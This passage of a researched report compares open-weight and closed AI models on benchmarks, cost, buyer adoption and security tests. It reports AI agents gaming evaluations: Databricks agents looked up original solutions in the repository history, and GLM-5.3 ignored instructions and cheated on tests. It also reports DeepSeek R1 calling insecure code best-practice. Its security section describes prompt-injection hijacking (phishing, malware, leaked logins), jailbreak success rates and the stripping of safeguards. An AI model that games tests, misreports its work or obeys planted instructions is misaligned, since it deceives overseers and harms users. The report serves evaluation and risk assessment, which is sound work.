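The token limits are harder to defend. CAISI gives every model the same token limit on agent tests to keep the comparison fair. But buyers budget in dollars, and the same sum buys several times as many GLM tokens as Opus tokens, so the limit may stop the cheaper model before a paying customer would. Practitioners raised a related complaint about a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which counted text the model reread from its cache towards the limit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concedes in *How Far Behind the Frontier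 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it wasn't tuned for them.

### Why the estimates differ

| Who measured | When (2026) | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May | Average of the leaders | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two private | 8 months |
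| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, one private | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September | Trend across models | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 6 months |

Some of the spread reflects progress over time, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out half a year after V4 Pro. Much of the rest comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares about 110 scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, on purpose or by accident, or on similar questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which is public. Private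 tests may also be harder or newer.

The measured gap also depends on the mix of tests. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Dborin, a founder of the host Doubleword, used the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index to project when it would close. Across 18 separate tests, however, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed just under five months, and that coding explained most of the difference. On 3 December, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days.

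Measuring lag in months also exaggerates small differences in score when the top score among closed models is not rising. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, which put it ahead of GPT-5, then more than eight months old, but behind Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. A score about two points higher or lower would have changed its lag by three months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 was wider, from 148 to 159.

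Scores on old tests also approach the maximum over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, groups benchmarks by era and sets the best score in each era to 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught GPT-4o on the tests of its era, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, but OpenAI had already previewed its first reasoning model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

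### Results by type of work

Open-weight models have done best at building web interfaces. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first around 19 July 2026 on Code Arena, a public leaderboard for generated web pages. The ranking is based on visitors' votes, so it reflects which pages people prefer and shows little about the quality of the underlying code.

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents type commands into a computer to install, repair or run software. At the launch of GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported scores of 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3 on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists version 2.1 among its legacy tests and uses version 4.0 in its main index, so the higher score is of little use to a buyer comparing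 GLM-5.3 with today's closed models.

In software engineering, the best open-weight models are close behind the leaders. Z.ai reported a score of 66.9% for GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. DeepSWE's June leaderboard (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 67%, for $7.23 a task, and Claude Fable 5 at 70%, for $21.63. KrASIA reported that FrontierSWE, an independent ranking, put GLM-5.3 second to Fable 5. Most other open-weight models do worse. In June, Akita on Rails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) placed nearly all of them in the second tier or lower. The exception was Kimi K2.7 Code, which came eighth overall with 86 points out of 100, at $0.30 a run.

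Expert office work is a weaker area for open-weight models. The best-known test is OpenAI's GDPval, in which models produce the documents and spreadsheets that professionals make. Artificial Analysis still runs its own version but has moved it out of its main index in favour of newer tests of knowledge work. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, with about the information a new employee would get, one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even on those. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, but the result fits CAISI's finding that the gap appears on longer work.

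The models are probably also weak at handling very long texts, though the evidence is thinner. Z.ai sells GLM-5.4 as accepting up to a million tokens, but a model may accept far more text than it can use well. Akita on Rails puts the minimum for serious programming at about 200,000 usable tokens, and found in June that most open models fell far short of that. Artificial Analysis has retired its general long-context test, so its main index no longer measures this directly.

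The most careful measurements are in cybersecurity, where open-weight models trail closed ones by several months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, but that the lag was longer on simulated networks that require many-step attacks.

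One simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacking a real network would be harder for every model.

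GLM-5.3 has since become the strongest open-weight model for cyber capabilities. CAISI ranked it first on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of half a year earlier. It is still very capable. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

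The gap may be smaller for a company's own security team than these scores suggest. CAISI and UK AISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, and the safeguards may also block legitimate security work.

### Databricks' test on its own code

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe a private benchmark they built to find out which models could do the work of programmers at Databricks, an American data and AI company. They chose recent code changes that people had written and that came with good automated tests. For each change, they gave the agent the goal but not the solution, hid the tests, let it work until it reported that it was finished, and then ran the tests. They didn't use another model to judge the code,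 because they had found that such judges reward answers that sound right.

Some early scores looked too good. The team read the agents' logs and found that agents could look up the original solution in the repository's history, so it cut off access to the history during each run.

GLM-5.2 placed in the top tier, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8, and cost $1.28 per task against Opus's $1.94. That 34% saving is much smaller than the list prices suggest, since GLM-5.2's list price was less than a third of Opus's. Sonnet 5's standard rates were $3 and $15, according to Amplifying, and Databricks counts Opus 4.8 as about 1.7 times as expensive, or roughly $5 and $25. Sonnet 5 was cheaper than Opus per token but cost more per task, at $2.09, because it used 1.9 times as many tokens. It also passed fewer tasks, 81% against Opus's 87%.

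Databricks does not say how many tasks the benchmark contains, and a small set can hide a real difference of several points. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells a gateway to many models and has been working to serve GLM itself. Still, it acted on the result and plans to make GLM-5.2 the everyday coding model for its developers, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*. About a quarter of the work its engineers give to agents is simple and about 60% is of medium difficulty, so a model a few months behind the frontier can do most of it.

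### From test scores to work

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model did well. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used one that Z.ai supplies for maths questions and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A company that words its questions differently may get worse results than the published scores suggest.

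Reasoning effort is another such setting. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's published scores all came from its maximum setting, which typically uses many more tokens than closed models do on similar tests. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind in general ability, roughly double Raschka's figure of 95 days for the same model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert similarly writes that closed models are generally more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. These are experienced users' judgements and are hard to check, but the Epoch office test results are consistent with them.

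The cost of running a coding agent also depends on its harness, the program that feeds files to the model, carries out its commands and returns the output. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models through different harnesses and found that quality stayed the same while the cost per task sometimes more than doubled. The cheaper harness, Pi, sent the model about a third as much text at each step. On those tasks, changing the harness could save more than switching from Opus to GLM-5.2.

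A model's performance can also depend on which copy a buyer gets. Hosts can save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation and can reduce quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of the original 16, because Z.ai itself appeared to serve that version, and still matched Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. But CAISI did not test any outside host's copy, and it warns that results from hosted services may differ from its own. A buyer can check a host's copy by running a benchmark with a published score on it and comparing the two scores.

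## Why buyers might pass over a cheaper model

In the summer of 2025, open-weight models cost about a sixth as much as proprietary ones and scored nearly as high on common benchmarks, but most buyers still chose proprietary models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that this choice cost buyers $24.8 billion that year. Daniel Yue teaches at Georgia Tech. Frank Nagle is a research scientist at MIT, and in May 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, appointed him as its advising chief economist.

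### What Nagle and Yue measured

The researchers used records from the gateway OpenRouter for May to September 2025, which list each model's daily tokens, its hosts and their prices. They matched the models with scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They estimate that OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market.

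Open models averaged 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $4.2 million on the leading closed models and $142,000 on the leading open ones. Weighted by use, open models cost 16% as much as closed ones and scored 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average time an open model took to match the best closed score on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

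These figures cover all the open models on the platform, including Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of the strongest open models that year were Chinese, but the paper does not estimate savings for Chinese models separately.

Nagle and Yue also checked whether price and test scores could explain the low use of open models. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to usage in July 2025:

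log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (benchmark scores) + c × (open or closed)

They estimated c at −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, an open model got 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed model with the same price and scores. The estimate is rough because the version with every benchmark covers only 82 models, and the effect loses statistical significance once the equation lets scores have different effects for open and closed models. Other things being equal, models with higher scores on AIME, a maths competition, got fewer tokens, so buyers were probably not choosing by benchmark scores alone.

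### How the estimate reaches $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue's savings estimate starts with pairs of models. They call a closed model "dominated" in a given week if some open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67% on GPQA and 46% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and cost $2.00 per million tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 75% and 52% on the same tests and cost $0.18, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

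For June to August 2025, the study simulated moving all the tokens of every dominated closed model to an open model that beat it, leaving the other closed models alone. Where several open models qualified, it tried three rules: pick the one with the highest score, the lowest price, or the best score for the money. Running each rule on four benchmarks gave twelve results. On average, 92% of closed models were dominated, and these accounted for 79% of closed models' tokens.

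Open models could beat many closed ones despite scoring only 90% as high, for two reasons. The 90% compares the models people were actually using, whereas the simulation moves customers to better open ones. And many customers were using small or older closed models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which a good open model could beat.

Across the twelve results, Nagle and Yue report savings of 57% to 80% of spending, with a median of 70.6%. OpenRouter's customers spent about $49 million in those fourteen weeks, or $182 million a year at that rate, so the median saving was about $128 million a year.

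To scale this up, they needed the size of the whole market. They took it from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Menlo estimated that companies spent $3.5 billion on model APIs in 2024, and Nagle and Yue read its newer figure of $8.4 billion as the total for the first half of 2025. To estimate the second half, they assumed that the rate of spending followed an exponential curve, f(t) = Ae^(kt), with t in years from the start of 2024. The two totals fix the two unknowns:

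∫ f(t) dt from 0 to 1 = 3.5

∫ f(t) dt from 1 to 1.5 = 8.4

This gives A = 0.896 and k = 2.304. Because e^2.304 is about 10, spending on this curve grows tenfold every year. It totals $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the whole year, 70.6% of which is $24.8 billion.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving their users. Without open models, those users would have had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, which would have cost between $350 million and $1.23 billion more across the market. This saving is small partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models were also cheap. Nagle and Yue concede that customers could have got some of the larger $24.8 billion saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models, so part of it comes from people paying for old models and has little to do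 with openness.

### How well the assumptions hold

The market size is the least certain part, because many different curves fit the same two totals. In their appendix, Nagle and Yue also fit a straight line and a power curve, which give much smaller markets. Other estimates are smaller still. Gartner (2025), a research firm, forecast in July 2025 that worldwide spending on generative AI models would reach $14.2 billion that year. In December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in Menlo's *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, put the year's spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion. The table applies the 70.6% rate to each figure.

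| Basis for the 2025 market | Market, billions | Saving at 70.6%, billions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue, scaled up | $60.4 | $42.6 |
| Google's token count, scaled up | $42.7 | $30.2 |
| Menlo's totals, exponential curve | $35.1 | $24.8 |
| Menlo's totals, power curve | $24.9 | $17.6 |
| Menlo's totals, straight line | $21.2 | $15.0 |
| Gartner's forecast | $14.2 | $10.0 |
| Tully and colleagues' total for the year | $12.5 | $8.8 |

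Menlo's figures are hard to reconcile. If companies spent $8.4 billion by June and $12.5 billion by December, they spent less in the second half than in the first, in a year of fast growth. Menlo Ventures' press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), describes the first figure as spending in the first six months. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, treats it as the level that spending had reached by mid-year. If that is right, the figure is probably an annual rate, and Nagle and Yue's curve starts far too high. Menlo also changed its definitions, and its December total is too low for this purpose because it leaves out models served by clouds and specialist hosts.

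The $60.4 billion figure at the top of the table is the least believable. It is based on an estimate that OpenAI earned about $2.2 billion a year from its API, which would be less than 4% of such a market, but Tully and colleagues gave OpenAI 27% of companies' spending on language models. OpenAI's customers probably buy mostly from OpenAI directly, so its sales on OpenRouter are a poor guide to the size of the market.

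The 70.6% rate rests on the assumption that benchmark scores reflect quality. According to Demirer and colleagues, programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's recent use. Much of that work involves changing large existing programs, while LiveCodeBench uses short puzzles from coding competitions. The simulation counts Claude Sonnet 4, a favourite of programmers, as dominated, even though none of the four benchmarks tests that kind of work. In later capability tests, open-weight models fell furthest behind on long tasks. The simulation also counts any margin, however small, as a win. Under the lowest-price rule, the average LM Arena rating rose by only 11 points, to 1,382, which on the usual rating scale means that voters would prefer the open model about 52% of the time. If the other model were slightly better at something the votes don't measure, that would be enough to reverse the preference.

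The simulation also replaces each closed-model token with one open-model token at full price. That probably overstates the savings for coding agents, which reread a lot of text at a discount, and for open models that need more tokens to do the same job.

Nagle and Yue price every open model at its cheapest host. They report that using the median host's price gives similar results, which is plausible because prices differ much less between hosts than between open and closed models. But a buyer may not want the cheapest host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tested the same models at different hosts and found that the more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but that buyers couldn't tell from price which ones gave better answers on a given task. Demirer and colleagues found that in about 14% of cases a host took more than five times as long to start replying as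 the fastest host of the same model. Nagle and Yue's simulation may therefore combine the price of one host with the test score of a better one.

Nagle and Yue's estimate also uses a small platform to represent the whole market. They argue that this makes the estimate cautious, because people who join a gateway that sells many models are more willing than most to try open ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) partly supports them. It describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and predicts that large companies will change models more slowly.

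The calculation also depends on how much each switch would save, which OpenRouter's data may exaggerate. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which may pay less than list price. Anthropic's fairly expensive models also took about 62% of the leading models' revenue on OpenRouter in the week of 14 September, compared with the 40% of companies' spending that Tully and colleagues estimated for 2025. Because OpenRouter's users spend so much on Claude, they have more to save than the average company.

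Even the share of open models on OpenRouter is uncertain. Nagle and Yue found that it stayed between 15% and 30%. Demirer and colleagues describe a rise to 45% by August 2025 and a fall to 25% by December, although they write in their introduction that it never reached 30%. By June 2026 the share had risen to 69% of tokens, according to the investor Tunguz.

The finding that open models were much cheaper for similar scores is better supported than the dollar total. Demirer and colleagues used a different capability index and found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but that customers still used them less.

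### Three ways of not buying

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a blog post in which Nagle describes value "left on the table when organizations overlook open alternatives". "Overlook" is a claim about the reason, but in their paper Nagle and Yue write that they can't tell the possible reasons apart. A usage record lists the model a customer called, but not what the customer thought of the others.

Companies that don't buy a cheaper open model have not always overlooked it. Some may never have considered it, but others may have compared it with other models and turned it down, for example after testing Qwen and finding it worse at their own work. A law or a customer contract may also forbid a company to use the model, as when a supplier's government customer bans Chinese models.

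A company's own ban is harder to classify. An employee whose security department has blocked DeepSeek can't use it, but the company could lift the ban at any time. The ban counts as rejecting the model if the department studied the risk first, and as overlooking it if the department blocked it after reading a headline.

Leaving a product off the shortlist can also be sensible. The marketing paper *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) argues that buyers consider another product only if they expect to gain more than the effort of considering it. Suppose a company would spend $30,000 in staff time to test and move to an open model that cuts its bill by 70%. If it now spends $200,000 a month, it recovers the cost in about a week. If it spends $2,000 a month, that takes 21 months, by which time both models will be out of date.

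The growing number of models makes the problem worse. Demirer and colleagues count 253 models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 651 by December. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that a typical model's chance of being tried even once falls month by month as the field gets more crowded.

### Rival explanations

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why people didn't use open models. Some are buyer preferences that researchers can't observe, and the others are gaps in buyers' information. Economists and marketing researchers had studied most of these in other markets long before language models existed.

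The simplest explanation is that models differ in quality in ways the data don't show. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) gave each car model a term for qualities that buyers notice but researchers have no data on. Without such a term, when an expensive car sells well, its buyers appear indifferent to price. Unmeasured quality may have a similar effect in data from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, finds that across different models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open model and found that a 10% price cut brought about 11% more use. Part of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which steers requests towards cheap hosts. Still, the two results suggest that price matters a lot when the product is the same, and that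 customers don't regard different models as the same product. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that businesses trying to build with open models still find the best closed ones better at most things.

Switching costs are the expense of changing from one product to another. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance*, compared new employees at a large company, who had to pick a health plan, with established staff, who could keep their old one. Many established staff kept a plan that had become a worse buy than another, no matter how much care they needed. With language models, the cost comes from reworking prompts and software that a team has adjusted to one model. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that the $25 billion estimate excludes these costs.

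When buyers change models, they mostly stay with the same vendor. In Menlo's survey of 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025, 66% had upgraded with their existing provider in the past year, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed vendor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues found that it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and hardly affected use of other companies' models. Switching costs could also protect open models once a company has installed one. Lambert writes in Interconnects that companies typically find a model that is good enough for a task and don't replace it.

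Defaults influence choices even when switching is easy. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began to enrol new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Far more joined, and many kept the contribution rate the company had picked. A preselected model in a coding tool may have the same effect on programmers. Bundled contracts add a financial reason to stay. Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, showed how a seller can profit by selling products as a package. If a company has already promised to spend a fixed sum with a cloud provider, a cheaper host elsewhere saves it nothing until it has used up that sum. On Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI's were the only widely used models at the time, Demirer and colleagues found that even firms using several models typically sent more than 90% of their tokens to one.

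Brand matters partly because managers want to avoid blame. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy one another even against their own judgement, because a mistake does less harm to a career when everybody made it. Nagle and Yue cite the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. A manager who picks an unfamiliar open model gets most of the blame if it fails but little of the money it saves. Vendors can reduce that risk with a contract, and in ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*, Nagle says closed providers can often give contractual assurances that open ones can't.

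Some buyers may avoid Chinese models because they are Chinese, even if they think highly of them. Klein, Ettenson and Morris (1998), in *The Animosity Model of Foreign Product Purchase*, surveyed consumers in Nanjing, where the Japanese army massacred civilians in 1937. Anger at Japan made people less willing to buy Japanese goods, whatever they thought of the quality. Menlo's mid-2025 report named reluctance to use Chinese companies' APIs as one reason open models had stopped gaining ground. Some of that reluctance may be a reasonable worry about data, which using an American host would resolve. But Nagle and Yue have met organisations that feared foreign agents would intercept their queries even if they ran the model on their own machines.

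Buyers may overlook a cheaper model because they don't know how good it is. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) found that pharmacists bought store-brand headache remedies far more often than other shoppers did, which suggests that many people pay for a brand because they don't know that the cheaper pill is the same. OpenRouter's customers are more like the pharmacists. They can see every model's price on one site and try another by changing a name in their software, yet in mid-2025 they still sent about 79% of their tokens to closed models. For those customers, at least, hidden differences in quality are a better explanation than ignorance or the technical difficulty of switching.

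Each explanation predicts something different about who buys open-weight models and when.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Hidden quality differences | Buyers who test models on their own work, without seeing the names, often prefer the closed one. Open models win easy work first and gain when better ones come out. |
| Switching costs | New companies and new projects use open models much more than old ones do. |
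| Defaults and bundled contracts | Use jumps when a cloud or coding tool adds an open model or preselects it, even if price and quality stay the same. |
| Brand and personal accountability | Owner-run firms move before large ones. Others follow once a well-known company has adopted a model, or when a trusted vendor backs it with a contract. |
| Country-of-origin aversion | Buyers pick American open models over better Chinese ones, even on the same American host. |
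| Lack of information | Specialists buy open models more than other buyers do, and showing buyers a comparison changes what they buy. |

Switching costs and defaults both predict that existing customers will stay with their current models. A team starting a new project, however, has no old software to rewrite but may still have its employer's cloud contract. If new projects use closed models as often as old ones do, switching costs are a poor explanation.

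The reason a company passes over a cheaper model also affects how much it would save by switching. If closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, the company would lose some of that quality, and the true saving would be smaller than the price gap. Switching costs also reduce the saving, though mostly in the first months. If a manager is only protecting their career, or has never heard of Qwen, the company could keep nearly all of the saving.

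## What security and content tests have found

Weights can't open a network connection, so the fear of foreign interception is misplaced for a self-hosted model that only answers questions. Nagle and Yue found this fear even among organisations that could host a model themselves. Other worries about Chinese models are harder to dismiss, because training puts some behaviour into the weights, and that behaviour is present in every copy of the model.

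### Which risks survive a change of host

A company that uses a Chinese developer's own API or app sends its text to a firm that Chinese law requires to assist state intelligence work. Under DeepSeek's privacy policy of early 2025, users' data went to servers in China. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) found that Americans' data passes through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. That would give the Chinese state an opportunity to read the data, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

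The evidence of ordinary carelessness is firmer. VentureBeat reports that the security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025 and that another firm, NowSecure, found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These problems were in DeepSeek's own service, so they didn't affect people who ran R1 elsewhere.

Running the models on a host outside China removes most of this risk. Two House committees want American companies to depend less on Chinese AI, but even they accept that American hosting makes users' text much less likely to end up in China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models this way. The new host could still leak or keep the text, as the seller of a closed model could. A buyer who uses a gateway also has to exclude Chinese providers in the settings, or the gateway may forward the text to one.

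The software around the weights also brings risks. Some downloads include program code that runs when the buyer loads the model, and older file formats can contain commands as well as weights. Safetensors, the format most developers now use, holds only the weights. The programs that serve models to users have also had security faults, whichever model they were running. A competent security team already knows how to manage these risks by reading the code before running it, requiring the safer format and installing updates.

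| Risk | Developer's own API | Host outside China | Buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in China receives the text | Yes | No, unless a Chinese firm owns the host | No |
| The operator leaks or keeps the text | Possible | Possible | Depends on the buyer's own security |
| Faults in model files and serving software | The developer has to fix them | The host has to fix them | The buyer has to fix them |
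| Weak resistance to hijacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political slant | Yes, plus any filter on the service | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| A hidden backdoor, if there is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by getting it to follow instructions planted in the email, web pages or code it reads. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also calls this indirect prompt injection. It works because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream of text.

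In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI placed it in a simulated office and hid attacks in its emails, calendar events and documents. The testers had collected 31 attacks from public sources, and for each model they used whichever had worked best in a practice round. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then ran a program that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

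The invented attacks better indicate the risk from a real attacker, who can keep trying. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). CAISI ran this part of the test with only one attacker's goal and one place to hide the attack, five times per model, so the ranking of the models is approximate. The comparison still shows that Chinese developers differ from one another. A company that ruled out GLM-5.2 because of R1's results would be relying on a test of another firm's model from a year earlier.

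Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored its instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same tests. Databricks had to block a similar shortcut for every agent in its coding benchmark, so cheating isn't peculiar to Chinese models. It still matters to companies, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break an employer's rules.

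The newest models may not do as well as GLM-5.2. CAISI has since tested GLM-5.3 and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3, but those tests measured how well the models attack other systems. In early December 2026, the newest CAISI assessment of a Chinese model that NIST listed was the one of GLM-5.3. Buyers therefore have no CAISI hijacking result for Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

### Harmful requests

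Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests to write malware. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around that training. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak got R1-0528 to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports similar rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

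Some American models were nearly as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's R1. When Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025, every one succeeded. In the same comparison, the success rate was 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. A developer's work on safeguards seems to explain these results better than its country does.

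In its 2026 test of GLM-5.2 and other models, CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

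Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time after launch, citing safety. According to Baptista and Chen, the company added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such safeguards are harder to enforce once the weights are public. The screening, for example, runs on Z.ai's servers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but the result is consistent with CAISI's finding that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select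 Committee, estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

In these comparisons, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and the Opus models as the public gets them, with extra filters for dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models as downloaded, without such filters. That is the right test for a company planning to host a Chinese model without adding anything, but it exaggerates how much worse the weights themselves are.

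Weak refusals also matter less to most buyers than headlines suggest. A company that uses GLM to sort invoices won't ask it for malware, but if the company puts the model behind a public chatbot, strangers will, and the answers will appear under the company's name. Much of the harm falls on third parties who don't use the model. The House committees cite reports that a hacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made tool that used a DeepSeek model. A bank is equally exposed to that attack whether or not it buys Chinese models.

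### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The researchers took 50 programming tasks and added background details irrelevant to the programming, such as where the customer was based or which group it belonged to. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, they used 121 versions of these details and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. They scored each reply from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

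R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without politically sensitive trigger words, according to Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present*. With words such as "Tibet", "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" (a spiritual movement banned in China), the rate rose by as much as half, to about 28%. In a payment-handling example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 was given trigger words and wrote secret values directly into the code, read user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. Its response nevertheless described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

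The effect is probably real, but the largest figure probably overstates it. Each version of the prompt had 250 runs (50 tasks, five times each), so a true rate of 19% can easily come out five points higher or lower by chance. The largest of 121 results is likely to be partly luck. The researchers describe the effect as a long-run average and don't claim that R1 fails every time a trigger appears, according to SecurityBrief UK.

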